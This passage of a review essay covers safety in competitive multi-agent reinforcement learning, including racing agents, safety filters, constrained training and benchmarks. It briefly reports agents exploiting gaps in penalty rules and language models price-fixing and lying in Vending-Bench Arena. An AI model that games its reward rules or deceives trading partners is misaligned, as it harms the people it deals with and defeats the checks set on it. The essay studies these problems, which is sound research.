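| The game's built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents | Best on both team score and collisions |
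| Built-in drivers only | Middling team scores, many collisions |
| Trained agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive, because they avoided other cars |

The built-in drivers behaved too uniformly to prepare an agent for other opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents had a different problem, which Sony AI compares to "learned helplessness". They usually collided when they were near another car, whatever they did, so they learned to keep away, much like the agent that had pulled over. A large penalty makes each collision count more against the agent, and aggressive opponents make collisions more likely. Either can make the expected penalty for trying to pass greater than the expected benefit. A penalty that works against one set of opponents may therefore be too large or too small against another.

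The test somewhat favoured the mixed population, because the October agent had trained against that mixture. Even so, it shows that the penalties alone did not produce fair driving, since the designers also chose the opponents by hand.

Ordinary self-play was not enough either. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself will not expect this, so it hits the car in front and takes the penalty, although the human made the mistake. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, one player's poor move cannot get the other penalized.

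### Why fault is hard to define

Blame is hard to assign in cases like the early-braking driver's because it depends on what each driver could reasonably have expected, which is not visible at the moment of contact. The data GT Sophy received from the game showed that it had touched another car but not whether it deserved a penalty. Stewards accept some light, accidental contact, and they consider how the contact affected both cars in the following seconds. Their rules are ambiguous and leave much of this to judgement.

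People also disagree about good driving. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who knew the game to judge which agent in a pair of trained agents was better at winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The ten people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have been about speed rather than conduct, but a classifier trained on such judgements would inherit it.

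Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the road-traffic model from the first section, avoids these judgements by fixing in advance the distance each car must keep. This is a drawback in racing because the distance depends heavily on how hard the other car might brake. With the braking and response figures used earlier, two cars at 80 metres per second would need a gap of about 460 metres. In a simulated test in *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hartmann, Shiller and Azaria, 2022), six cars at roughly that speed averaged 65 metres from first to last. Assuming that both cars brake equally hard, at 15 metres per second squared, and that the rear car responds within 0.1 seconds reduces the required gap to about 9 metres. That would allow close racing, but the proof would fail whenever the front car had slightly better brakes.

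### Sportsmanship rules in a two-level game

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, wrote two racing customs as formulas. Both restrict a defender, the car in front, and use the same test for blocking. The defender blocks the attacker if it is ahead and the two cars overlap sideways:

Block = 1 if d_D > d_A and |e_D − e_A| ≤ W, and 0 otherwise

Here d is a car's distance along the track, e is its sideways position and W is the width of a car. The one-motion rule lets the defender move across to block only once. The defender breaks it if Block takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 in that order, at moments that need not be adjacent. The enough-space rule forbids the defender from blocking an attacker once that attacker has been unblocked, near the edge of the track and more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the defender, all at the same time.

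These rules are part of a planner rather than a learned policy. At the upper level, the cars take turns choosing whether to aim for a line one metre left or right of the centre, and a tree search looks for the best choices. At the lower level, the planner computes paths that form a generalized Nash equilibrium, with a minimum distance between the cars as the shared limit. It then scores the result for the defender as

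1.1 × own progress − attacker's progress − 15 if the defender broke a rule

In the main example, the attacker's top speed is 12 metres per second, the defender's is 10, and the plan covers 6 seconds. Holding the attacker back therefore gains the defender at most about 12 metres. If the score counts progress in metres, the penalty for breaking a rule always outweighs the gain. A longer plan or a larger difference in speed would need a larger penalty.

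Huang and colleagues ran the game from 50 random starting positions and varied which car's planner took the rules into account. These are the results for the one-motion rule on a straight:

| Planner that includes the rule | Attacker's average lead at the end | Defender's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% |
| Attacker's only | −2.10 m | 94% |
| Defender's only | −2.10 m | 0% |
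| Both | 4.27 m | 0% |

The attacker gets past only if both planners include the rule. In the first row, the defender rarely breaks the rule, but only because the attacker expects to be blocked again and seldom tries to pass. When the attacker does try, the same kind of defender breaks the rule almost every time. A low violation rate can therefore mean that the agent had few occasions to break the rule.

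The formula also has a loophole for the attacker. Block depends only on the cars' relative positions, not on which car moved. If the attacker weaves in and out behind a defender that drives straight, Block can go 0, 1, 0, 1, and the defender has broken the rule. The attacker's score here does not include the defender's penalty, but a rival that stood to gain from a disqualification would have good reason to weave. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker whose planner ignores the enough-space rule can still trigger it by accident and get past. They also note that the tree search scales badly to more cars or longer games.

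### Avoiding every collision, whoever is at fault

Hartmann and colleagues took the opposite approach and ignored fault. They built a controller for the simulation race of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a university competition. Under the race rules, an overtaking car had to avoid any car keeping to its racing line, and the organizers removed the overtaking car from the race if it failed to do so. The controller tried to avoid all collisions, including those for which the rules held the opponent responsible. It had no learned parts. It predicted where the other cars would go over the next three seconds and chose among eight possible manoeuvres.

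Six copies of the controller raced each other for 30 laps without a collision. In the final, against other teams' cars, the controller held third place for much of the race. With three laps to go, another car entered the controller's safety margin from the right. The controller's car was already at the left edge of the track, so it braked in the middle of a turn, spun off and finished sixth of seven.

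The controller had met its goal, since it hit nobody. But a car spinning at racing speed is a hazard, so counting only collisions misses part of the danger. The race against copies had not revealed this problem, because every car there left the others the same margin. Holding its line might have kept the car on the track and put the blame on the other driver, but it might also have caused a crash.

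### A successor that drives from a camera image

Later Gran Turismo agents were still trained with a penalty for any contact and a larger one for worse contact. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) used both penalties to train an agent that receives only a small forward-facing image and readings from its own car. During training, a second network that evaluated the agent's actions also received the exact positions of nearby cars.

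Under the published weights, the penalty for light contact is small compared with the reward for a pass. The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress, plus 3 points for each metre it gains on an opponent who is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Going from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead therefore adds 180 points before discounting. The penalty for contact is 6 points plus half the square of the difference in speed. If speed is in metres per second, the penalty is 8 points at a difference of 2, and the difference must reach almost 19 metres per second, or 67 kilometres per hour, before a single time step of contact cancels the 180 points. The penalties therefore discourage hard or needless contact but can still make a nudge worthwhile if it makes a pass possible. A nudge can also unsettle the agent's own car, which probably deters it further.

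In the tests, the agent started last and raced 19 built-in drivers for four laps. On two of three tracks, it outperformed a human champion who faced the same task. On the third, Sarthe, it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than either the champion or a version of GT Sophy. Yet Lee and colleagues had selected a version of the agent with less contact than the champion's worst run. They suggest that chance played a part, because even from identical starts the cars' positions can differ widely after the first corner, where most collisions happen.

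Lee and colleagues trained their agent only against built-in drivers and tested it against the same kind. When GT Sophy was trained this way, it had many collisions in races against other opponents. Lee and colleagues leave races against top human drivers to future work, so we don't know whether their agent has the same weakness.

### Rewards written by a language model

A language model might do some of the trial and error that hand-written penalties require. Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the data available from the game and a one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model wrote ten reward functions in code. A filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. One of the researchers commented on the winner, and those comments went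 into the next request for reward functions. After four rounds, the researchers trained for longer with the last winner's reward function.

All 200 reward functions they analysed included some form of collision avoidance. GT Sophy's own reward, by then the product of years of expert work, had a fixed penalty for any contact and a second penalty that applied only if the agent was at fault under a complicated rule. So its designers had gone back to using a fault rule, this time alongside a fixed penalty.

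To compare agents, Ma and colleagues needed a score that did not reward reckless driving. They counted an agent as last if it exceeded limits on time in contact with other cars and time off the course. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value recorded among them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the evaluation in GT Sophy's favour, since every GT Sophy agent passes by definition.

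| Method, ten runs each | Final agents within the limits | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Ten rewards per round, language-model comments | 3 | 1 |

The full method thus beat GT Sophy in three of ten runs on a score that favoured GT Sophy. Without a person's comments, seven of ten agents exceeded the limits. A model newer than GPT-4o might need less help.

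Staying within the limits shows only that an agent was no worse than the worst of five GT Sophy agents on two measures. Contact time does not reflect fault, and it counts long, gentle contact more heavily than a short, violent collision. All the opponents in the evaluation were built-in drivers. The evaluation also ranked each agent's 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, so a rare disastrous race would be left out.

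Ma and colleagues also adjusted the weights in the reward functions from two of their weaker runs until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those from their best run, then trained new agents with them. In one case, the agent finished higher than before but collided more.

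## Can safety be enforced without making the agent easy to beat?

Sony AI worried that human players would bully a timid racing agent off the road. Experiments with cautious vehicles suggest that the worry was justified, because most people take advantage of a machine once they learn that it always gives way. A safety method for contests therefore has to prevent harm without giving the opponent a reliable way to win.

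### People who bully cautious cars

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people steered a car towards a one-lane bridge in an online game while a self-driving car approached from the other end. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. For 18 of them, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. Sixteen of those 18 took the bridge out of turn, all of them more than once.

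For another 37 participants, the car retaliated. If a participant bullied it, the car took the bridge first in the next round and crept across, so the participant could earn no more than about 2 cents. Of the 31 participants who bullied this car, 14 did so only once. The car also sounded its horn, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from the lost money. Retaliation also requires another round against the same opponent.

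Game-theoretic models predict the same problem on ordinary streets. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, studied whether pedestrians could dominate cars programmed to avoid accidents. In Millard-Ball's model, as UC Santa Cruz describes it, pedestrians can act with impunity around such cars, which slows the cars in city traffic. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2022) warns that human drivers may also take more risks once they learn that the other side is "playing the coward".

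A car can also discourage bullying within a single meeting by not always giving way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with a real vehicle. They used Sequential Chicken, a version of Chicken in which both sides repeatedly choose between fast and slow as they approach each other. At equilibrium, each side becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, but there is always a small chance that neither does. This chance of a collision gives the pedestrian a reason to yield.

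In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of the vehicle, which moved at up to 0.2 metres per second. The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when a "crash" counted as no worse for them than a three-second delay. This figure may be so low because the vehicle was slow and a safety operator on board could cut the power. The operator did so three times, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

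Neither remedy suits an agent that meets its opponent only once and must never cause a crash. The agent has to win using only safe actions, and training methods differ in how they try to achieve this.

### Training a policy to be safe

The simplest method is early termination, which ends the training match as soon as the agent violates a safety condition. The agent then loses any reward it could still have earned. For the racing drones, this loss was the main deterrent against crashing. The deterrent is weaker for an agent that is already losing. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a defeat or a violation is worth −1. An agent with an even chance of winning expects 0, so a violation lowers its expected reward by 1. An agent with a 5% chance expects −0.9, so a violation lowers its expected reward by only 0.1, and it has good reason to risk a violation for a chance to win.

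Lagrangian training puts a price on violations and adjusts the price automatically. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit. The algorithm changes the policy to increase

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and then updates the price λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. For example, with a limit of two violations per hundred matches, an actual rate of ten and η = 10, λ rises by 0.8 per update. This replaces some of the trial and error used to set GT Sophy's penalties. But C(π) also depends on the opponents. If a rival learns to provoke violations, λ rises even though the agent's policy has not changed, and the agent becomes more timid. After training, λ is fixed, so it cannot respond to a more aggressive opponent in a real match.

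Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the agent within its cost limit throughout training. At each update, it uses recent matches to estimate how a small change in policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for small changes.

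Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this method to several agents. They proved that an agent's new cost is at most

old cost + estimated change + ν · Σₕ Dₕ

where Dₕ measures how far agent h's policy has moved and the sum covers all agents. The factor ν is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest amount by which a single action changes the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times A. If just one rival's policy moves by 0.001, the bound rises by almost 40 times A, which leaves little of the guarantee. The method therefore needs every agent to change slowly. Gu and colleagues prove that it works for a team with a shared reward, but a competitor has no reason to learn more slowly for the agent's benefit.

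### Checking every action

These methods leave the trained policy to act unchecked. Shields and safety filters instead check each action before the agent carries it out. A shield is built from a formal rule, such as "the two robots never enter the same cell", and a finite-state model of the environment. A program uses these to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks them.

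*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example of why it is harder to enforce safety without needless restrictions when there are several agents. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0. This rules out (1, 0), which is safe and would be better for the team. The paper's solution is a contract in which agent 2 commits to choosing 0, so that agent 1's shield can permit 1.

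This is the merging game if 1 means "go" and 0 means "yield". But in a contest, neither car gains by promising to yield. Without a promise, each shield makes its car yield every time, like the self-driving car that always backed off the bridge.

A safety filter works directly with continuous quantities such as position and speed. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes one built to assist human drivers in a racing simulator. Like Li and Azizan's method, it relies on a safety margin, here g(s), which is negative when the car is off the track or touching another car. V(s) is the smallest margin the car would ever reach from state s if driven as safely as possible, and the filter keeps the car in states where V(s) is at least zero.

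The simplest filter intervenes only at the last moment. In the earlier example of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, it brakes fully when the wall is 25 metres ahead. A smoother kind, based on a control barrier function, limits how fast the margin may shrink. If the limit is 10% per step, a margin of 10 metres can shrink at most to 9 metres after one step and 8.1 after two. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the driver or policy proposed.

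With an opponent present, the filter also has to allow for the worst the opponent could do:

V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of min over b of V(s′) )

Here a is the agent's action, b is the opponent's and s′ is the next state. Exact methods cannot handle more than about six continuous variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the solution. One network learns to keep the robot safe, an adversary network learns to make it fail, and a third estimates V. The first network provides the fallback action that the filter uses when no better action is safe.

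### Does a filter have to cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single agent that trains with a perfect safety filter and keeps it afterwards can earn as much reward as the best policy that never violates the safety condition. A perfect filter blocks every action that could take the agent out of the largest possible safe region and changes nothing else.

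They also tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and, in one task, pillars. One filter checked each proposed action by simulating what would happen if the car then switched to the fallback. It allowed no violations during training, and the resulting policies earned at least as much reward as those trained with early termination or CPO. The check relied on the car being safe once it had stopped, which isn't true of a robot in a contest, because an opponent can run into it.

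In *Towards Optimal Head-to-head Autonomous Racing with Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023) used a filter only as a training aid. It initially kept their simulated racing car away from the walls, and they gradually phased it out because a permanent filter might have prevented the car from learning to race fast. In the test races, the car hit walls 250 times, compared with 360 times for a version trained without the filter, and its average lap was 0.4 seconds faster. But they acknowledge that they did not test a permanent filter, so we don't know whether removing it helped.

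### A contest in which a violation loses the match

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-agent theorem to two opponents. Its method, Safety to Competence (S2C), uses the same filter in training and in matches. The main test is a touchdown game between two simulated four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the line at the far end wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

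Wu and colleagues call their model a safety-critical Markov game. Each robot has a solo margin, based on its distance from the ground and from the edge of the field, and a coupled margin, based on its distance from the opponent. A robot violates safety when either margin is negative. If only one robot violates safety, it loses.

A collision puts both robots in violation, so Wu and colleagues assume unique fault attribution, which means a fixed rule blames exactly one player for every such state. In the touchdown game, the rule blames the robot that was moving faster towards the other.

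Each violation has exactly one loser, who receives −ρ while the other player receives +ρ, so the game stays zero-sum. Under standard conditions it has a value, so exploitability is well defined. This argument would not apply if the rule punished both robots for a collision. The rule in the touchdown game may also encourage a robot to step sideways into the path of a charging opponent. The robot is hardly moving towards the opponent when it does this, so the opponent gets the blame.

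### The theorem and its proof

For each player, consider the largest region in which that player can stay safe whatever the opponent does. An action is safe if it keeps the player in this region against every possible action of the opponent. A perfect filter φ then meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The theorem compares two games. In the filtered game, both players may propose any action, and perfect filters replace the unsafe ones. In the safe game, there are no filters, and both players may choose only safe actions. Wu and colleagues prove that the filtered strategies from a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game are also a Nash equilibrium of the safe game, provided both players start in their safe regions. An opponent that plays safely therefore cannot exploit either player.

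The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one player could gain in the safe game by switching to another safe policy. That player could propose the same actions in the filtered game, and the filter would leave them unchanged because they are safe. The player would gain there too, so the original pair would not be an equilibrium of the filtered game.

Under this approach, neither player's permitted actions depend on what the other chooses, so it also avoids the problem that shared limits can leave a game without a value.

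### Two stages of training

In the first stage, S2C builds an approximate filter for each robot without regard to winning. A fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary tries to make it fail, and a critic learns to estimate how safe each action is.

In the second stage, both robots learn to win with their filters switched on. Each policy proposes movements for the robot's 12 leg joints, and the simulator carries out the filtered version. The policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty for triggering it. It learns only from the outcomes, so if the filter keeps interrupting a run towards the line, the policy tends to find another route. In 35% of the parallel simulations, opponents come from a pool of past policies, and those that win about half the time are chosen more often.

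The same filter stays on during matches. It searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses the fallback if it finds none.

### Results in simulation

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other methods: early termination, a fixed penalty for violations, CPO and Lagrangian training. They also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added only after training. All nine methods played each other, with five training runs per method and 31,200 matches per method in each game. In the asymmetric game, an attacker must reach a line in time and a defender must stop it.

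The table shows percentages. An arrow shows the change when the filter was added after training.

| Training method | Symmetric game, wins | Symmetric game, safe rate | Asymmetric game, wins | Asymmetric game, safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
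| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

S2C won most often in both games. Its lead is clearest in the symmetric game, where no other method won more than 56%. In the asymmetric game, S2C is less clearly better than early termination without a filter, because the 9.4-point gap between them is smaller than the 12.5-point standard deviation in early termination's win rate across training runs.

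S2C was also among the safest methods, but it violated safety in one symmetric match out of ten. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation from a safe starting position, so the learned filter is not perfect.

Wu and colleagues measured exploitability in the symmetric game as the highest net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by matches) that any opponent in the test pool achieved. It was 0.11 against S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods. If there were no draws, the strongest opponent would have won about 56% of its matches against S2C and at least 77% against each of the other methods.

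### What happens if the filter comes later

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made all four baselines safer, by up to 22.4 points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter interrupted. The filtered baselines and S2C use the same filter in matches, so the baselines' much lower win rates are good evidence that training with the filter matters too.

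In the asymmetric game, a late filter can also make agents much easier to beat. The early-termination agent's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and it became no safer. The Lagrangian agent's win rate fell by 13.5 percentage points and the fixed-penalty agent's by 9.8, although both became safer. Only CPO, the weakest method in this game, improved on both measures. The robots come into close contact more often in the asymmetric game, so the filter probably intervenes more there.

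Anyone who adds a filter to a finished agent therefore needs to test the agent again with the filter in place. Wu and colleagues did not test an S2C policy that trains with the filter and then plays without it. That test would show how much safety the policy itself had learned.

### Ten trials against a human

Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play the asymmetric game against a human opponent. The robot ran S2C and the four baselines without added filters, with ten trials for each method in each role. The table shows how many of each ten trials succeeded and how many had no safety violations.

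| Training method | Attacking, touchdowns | Attacking, safe | Defending, attacker stopped | Defending, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The CPO defender never violated safety, but it also never succeeded. It moved passively across the field and did not contest the human's run. By safe rate alone, it would be the best defender in the experiment. The CPO robot violated safety in every trial as an attacker, so its perfect safety record as a defender came from staying out of the way rather than from a general ability to avoid danger.

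S2C had the most successes in both roles, but ten trials are too few to show that it outperforms early termination. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. The human also moved differently against each robot, with peak speed averaging 2.40 metres per second against the S2C defender and 1.30 against the CPO defender. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that S2C faced harder opposition, but it may also mean that the human did not need to run fast against a passive robot.

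### Opponents who don't play safely

The theorem covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions. In the merging game, for example, going is unsafe for each car because the other might go too, so perfect filters make both cars yield. Two cars that always yield are at an equilibrium of the safe game and have zero exploitability there. But an unfiltered car that always goes would take the gap from either of them every time without causing a crash, so the fault rule would never apply.

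A robot on a field has more safe options than a car at a merge. The S2C attacker, for example, learned to get past a defender by feinting. The number of safe options against a reckless opponent depends on the game. On a field 3 metres wide, an opponent willing to ram may leave very few actions that are safe against everything it could do.

The figure of 0.11 is a lower limit on S2C's exploitability, since a new opponent trained against S2C might do much better. Wu and colleagues argue that S2C withstands reckless opponents in practice, because the test pool included agents without filters. But those agents had not trained to beat S2C. The exploitability measure also favours the strongest method, because every baseline faced S2C, while S2C faced mostly weaker agents.

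S2C's training leaves a related gap. Both robots have filters, so neither practises against an opponent that threatens a collision to trigger the other robot's filter and push it back. Pedestrians testing Soni and Fox's safety operator came up with a similar tactic on their own.

The theorem also assumes that the filters make no errors. Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question how close the agents stay to an equilibrium when the filters and policies are imperfect.

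### Filters or varied opponents?

Geles and colleagues conclude from their league-trained drones that the path to robots that coexist safely lies in the demands of multi-agent interaction, "not in isolated safety constraints". Their results show that training against better opponents helps, but not that constraints are unnecessary, because none of the agents they compared had a safety filter.

The S2C experiment has the opposite gap, because Wu and colleagues varied how the agents learned safety but did not compare different pools of training opponents. S2C itself trains partly against past policies, and Wu and colleagues do not report how it performs without them.

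To make the missing comparison, researchers would train four groups of agents for the same contest, one for each combination of filter (with or without) and training opponents (past copies or a varied pool). All four groups would then face the same held-out opponents, including some that benefit when the agent crashes. I expect the filter to matter most against those opponents, because the drones trained against rivals that mostly had their own reasons to avoid a crash.

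## What do existing benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

To compare how safety filters perform against varied opponents, researchers need an environment in which agents compete, opponents can learn, and the software records safety violations separately from the result. Benchmark suites for safe multi-agent learning record violations, but their agents cooperate. Most suites for competitive learning record little besides who won. Races between model cars involve both opponents and crashes, but the published success rates often don't show how many attempts ended in a crash.

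### Robots divided into cooperating parts

When Gu and colleagues extended constrained policy optimisation to several agents, they found no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so they built two. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses simulated walking robots, and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms. In most tasks, the agents control different parts of a single robot. In one version of the four-legged ant, for example, two agents each control four joints. All agents receive the same reward.

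In one task, a many-legged robot walks down a corridor 9 metres wide. At every step it incurs a cost:

c = 0 if its body is at least 1.8 metres from the walls and at a height between 0.2 and 1.0

c = 1 otherwise

The robot therefore has a safe strip 5.4 metres wide down the middle. It also incurs the cost if it topples over. If it spends 30 of an episode's 1,000 steps too close to a wall, its cost is 30. The cost measures how long the robot is in danger but not how severe the danger is, so a step 1.7 metres from the wall counts as much as a step pressed against it.

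Other tasks work the same way. A robot running in a corridor with moving bombs incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within 9 metres of one. A robot arm lifting an object incurs the same cost whenever its gripper is within 2 centimetres of the table. The bombs are the closest these tasks come to an opponent, but they are obstacles with no reward of their own.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the need for coordination with two cars that both decide to cross a junction, each unaware of the other. Their tasks include no similar situation. When several agents share one body, a fall is equally bad for all of them, so no agent gains by pushing another into danger, and it hardly matters which one was at fault.

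A third suite, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, is much faster because it runs on graphics cards, but it too divides robots into cooperating parts. Kushwaha and colleagues list all three suites in their survey, along with driving simulators such as SMARTS.

### What a cost limit shows about a team

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 algorithms in 54 environments, some with one agent and some with several. It describes its multi-agent setting as "fully cooperative". In one group of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball. One joint of the forefinger can move 20 degrees either way, but each step in which it moves more than 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1.

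In the multi-agent velocity tasks, the parts of one robot earn more reward the faster it runs, but high speed also incurs a cost, with a limit of 25 per episode. The table shows the average reward, followed by the average cost, for three of the eight tasks. MAPPO is a standard multi-agent algorithm that ignores the cost. The other two algorithms are MACPO, the constrained method of Gu and colleagues, and the Lagrangian version of MAPPO.

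| Robot | MAPPO | Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents with four joints each | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0 | 2,169 / 3 |
| Half-cheetah, two agents with three joints each | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0 | 2,470 / 32 |
| Swimmer, two agents with one joint each | 40 / 102 | 28 / 60 | −4 / 21 |

On the ant, both safe methods stay far below the limit and earn a little over half of MAPPO's reward. On the swimmer, only MACPO meets the limit, but its reward is below zero, so it stays safe by failing at the task. The CPO robot that defended passively against a human had the same problem.

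MACPO exceeded the cost limit in four of the eight tasks. Gu and colleagues had proved that their method keeps costs within the limit at every update, but the proof covers an idealised algorithm. The practical version approximates the constraints, and they acknowledge that an update can violate them. MACPO consistently met its limits in their own benchmark suites, so a method's measured safety can depend on the benchmark even when there is no opponent.

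Ji and colleagues note that their suite leaves out some kinds of constraints, including those needed when people and AI systems work together. It also has no constraints on how an agent treats a rival, because its agents have no rivals.

### Did this change by 2026?

In some newer tests, agents have separate bodies and can at least collide with each other. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) modifies a simple two-dimensional world of moving particles so that each collision between agents adds to a cost, with the same limit for every agent. During training, the average cost settled close to the limit, whether it was set at 1 or 6, so the agents used up their allowance of collisions instead of avoiding collisions altogether. In a contest, such an allowance would be valuable, like the permitted crashes in the merging game, and rivals would compete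 over who gets to use it.

A count of collisions also doesn't show who caused them. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, address a version of this problem for teams. Suppose three robots carry a load and it hits an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, they may make conflicting corrections and get stuck. The method therefore divides the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation:

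cᵢ = N · Δc · zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ

N is the number of agents, and Δc is the amount by which the violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode. The method computes zᵢ from how much a small change in agent i's action would have changed the safety margin over the whole episode. Suppose the load moves 0.2 metres further into a forbidden area, and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 3:2:1. Their costs are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which still average 0.2.

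This method safely completed a simulated transport task 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. In a traffic-control task, it let through 50–68% more traffic.

This formula would assign fault poorly in a contest because it measures influence, not blame. Suppose two identical cars drive in one lane, each choosing its acceleration, and the rear car runs into the front one. A small change in either car's acceleration would have changed the gap by the same amount, so each car receives half of the cost, even if the rear car never braked. The influence zᵢ also has no sign, so an action that reduced the danger can count as much as one that increased it. Finally, a violation adds to the cost only if it is worse than every earlier one in the episode, so a second, milder collision adds nothing.

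*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) includes an attacker, but not as a player. The agents are again a team with a shared reward. The attacker slightly alters what some of them observe so that they choose actions that raise the team's safety cost. It knows the full state of the environment and the agents' algorithms. It also plans for how the unaffected agents will respond, since they may be able to compensate for their teammates' errors.

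Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage, which grows with the square of the number of compromised agents and in proportion to the size of the alterations. In their experiments, the attack caused more safety violations than earlier attacks but left the team's reward largely intact, so someone who monitored only the reward would miss the attack.

Safety training itself may help an attacker, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable. A rival in a contest could likewise benefit from studying an agent's safe habits. But a rival usually can't tamper with the agent's sensors, and its goal is to win, so results about attackers do not carry over directly.

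Other recent work on safe learning also involves no competing agents. *OmniPiano* (2026), for example, tests whether robots can play long piano pieces correctly while respecting physical limits.

### Games that record who won

Competitive suites lack a standard measure of safety. PettingZoo, a widely used software library, provides a common interface for many multi-agent games, including Atari games, chess and poker. After each action, an agent receives an observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether its game has ended. A researcher could store a safety cost in a field for extra information, but the interface does not require one. Safety-Gymnasium, by comparison, returns both a reward and a cost at every step.

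OpenSpiel, a collection of games from Google DeepMind, includes tools that calculate exploitability, so it can measure safety in the game theorist's sense in games small enough for the calculation. But most of its games have nothing comparable to a crash. In Neural MMO, many agents gather resources in a shared world, and attacking others is part of the game. A safety test would first have to specify which attacks are unacceptable.

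Google Research Football goes further than these suites because its simulated referee calls fouls and hands out yellow and red cards, which record some violations and attribute them to a player. Losing a sent-off player also weakens the team. But the standard reward is based on goals, so a team that fouls often and still wins gets full credit for the win. Researchers could report cards alongside goals without building a new environment. The cards would cover only what the game's referee treats as a foul, so an agent might learn to exploit gaps in those rules, as GT Sophy did with its penalties.

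Contests between language models record other kinds of conduct. In the chess matches on Kaggle Game Arena, a model that repeatedly proposes illegal moves forfeits the game. This tests whether the model can follow the rules, but illegal moves harm only the model that makes them. Vending-Bench Arena gives models more opportunities for misconduct, and Andon Labs reports price-fixing and lying separately from each model's earnings.

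### Overtaking with model cars

F1TENTH, since renamed RoboRacer, is a competition for self-driving cars about one-tenth the size of a racing car. The cars are cheap and slow enough for teams to risk collisions that would be too expensive at full size. Teams race against the clock and against each other.

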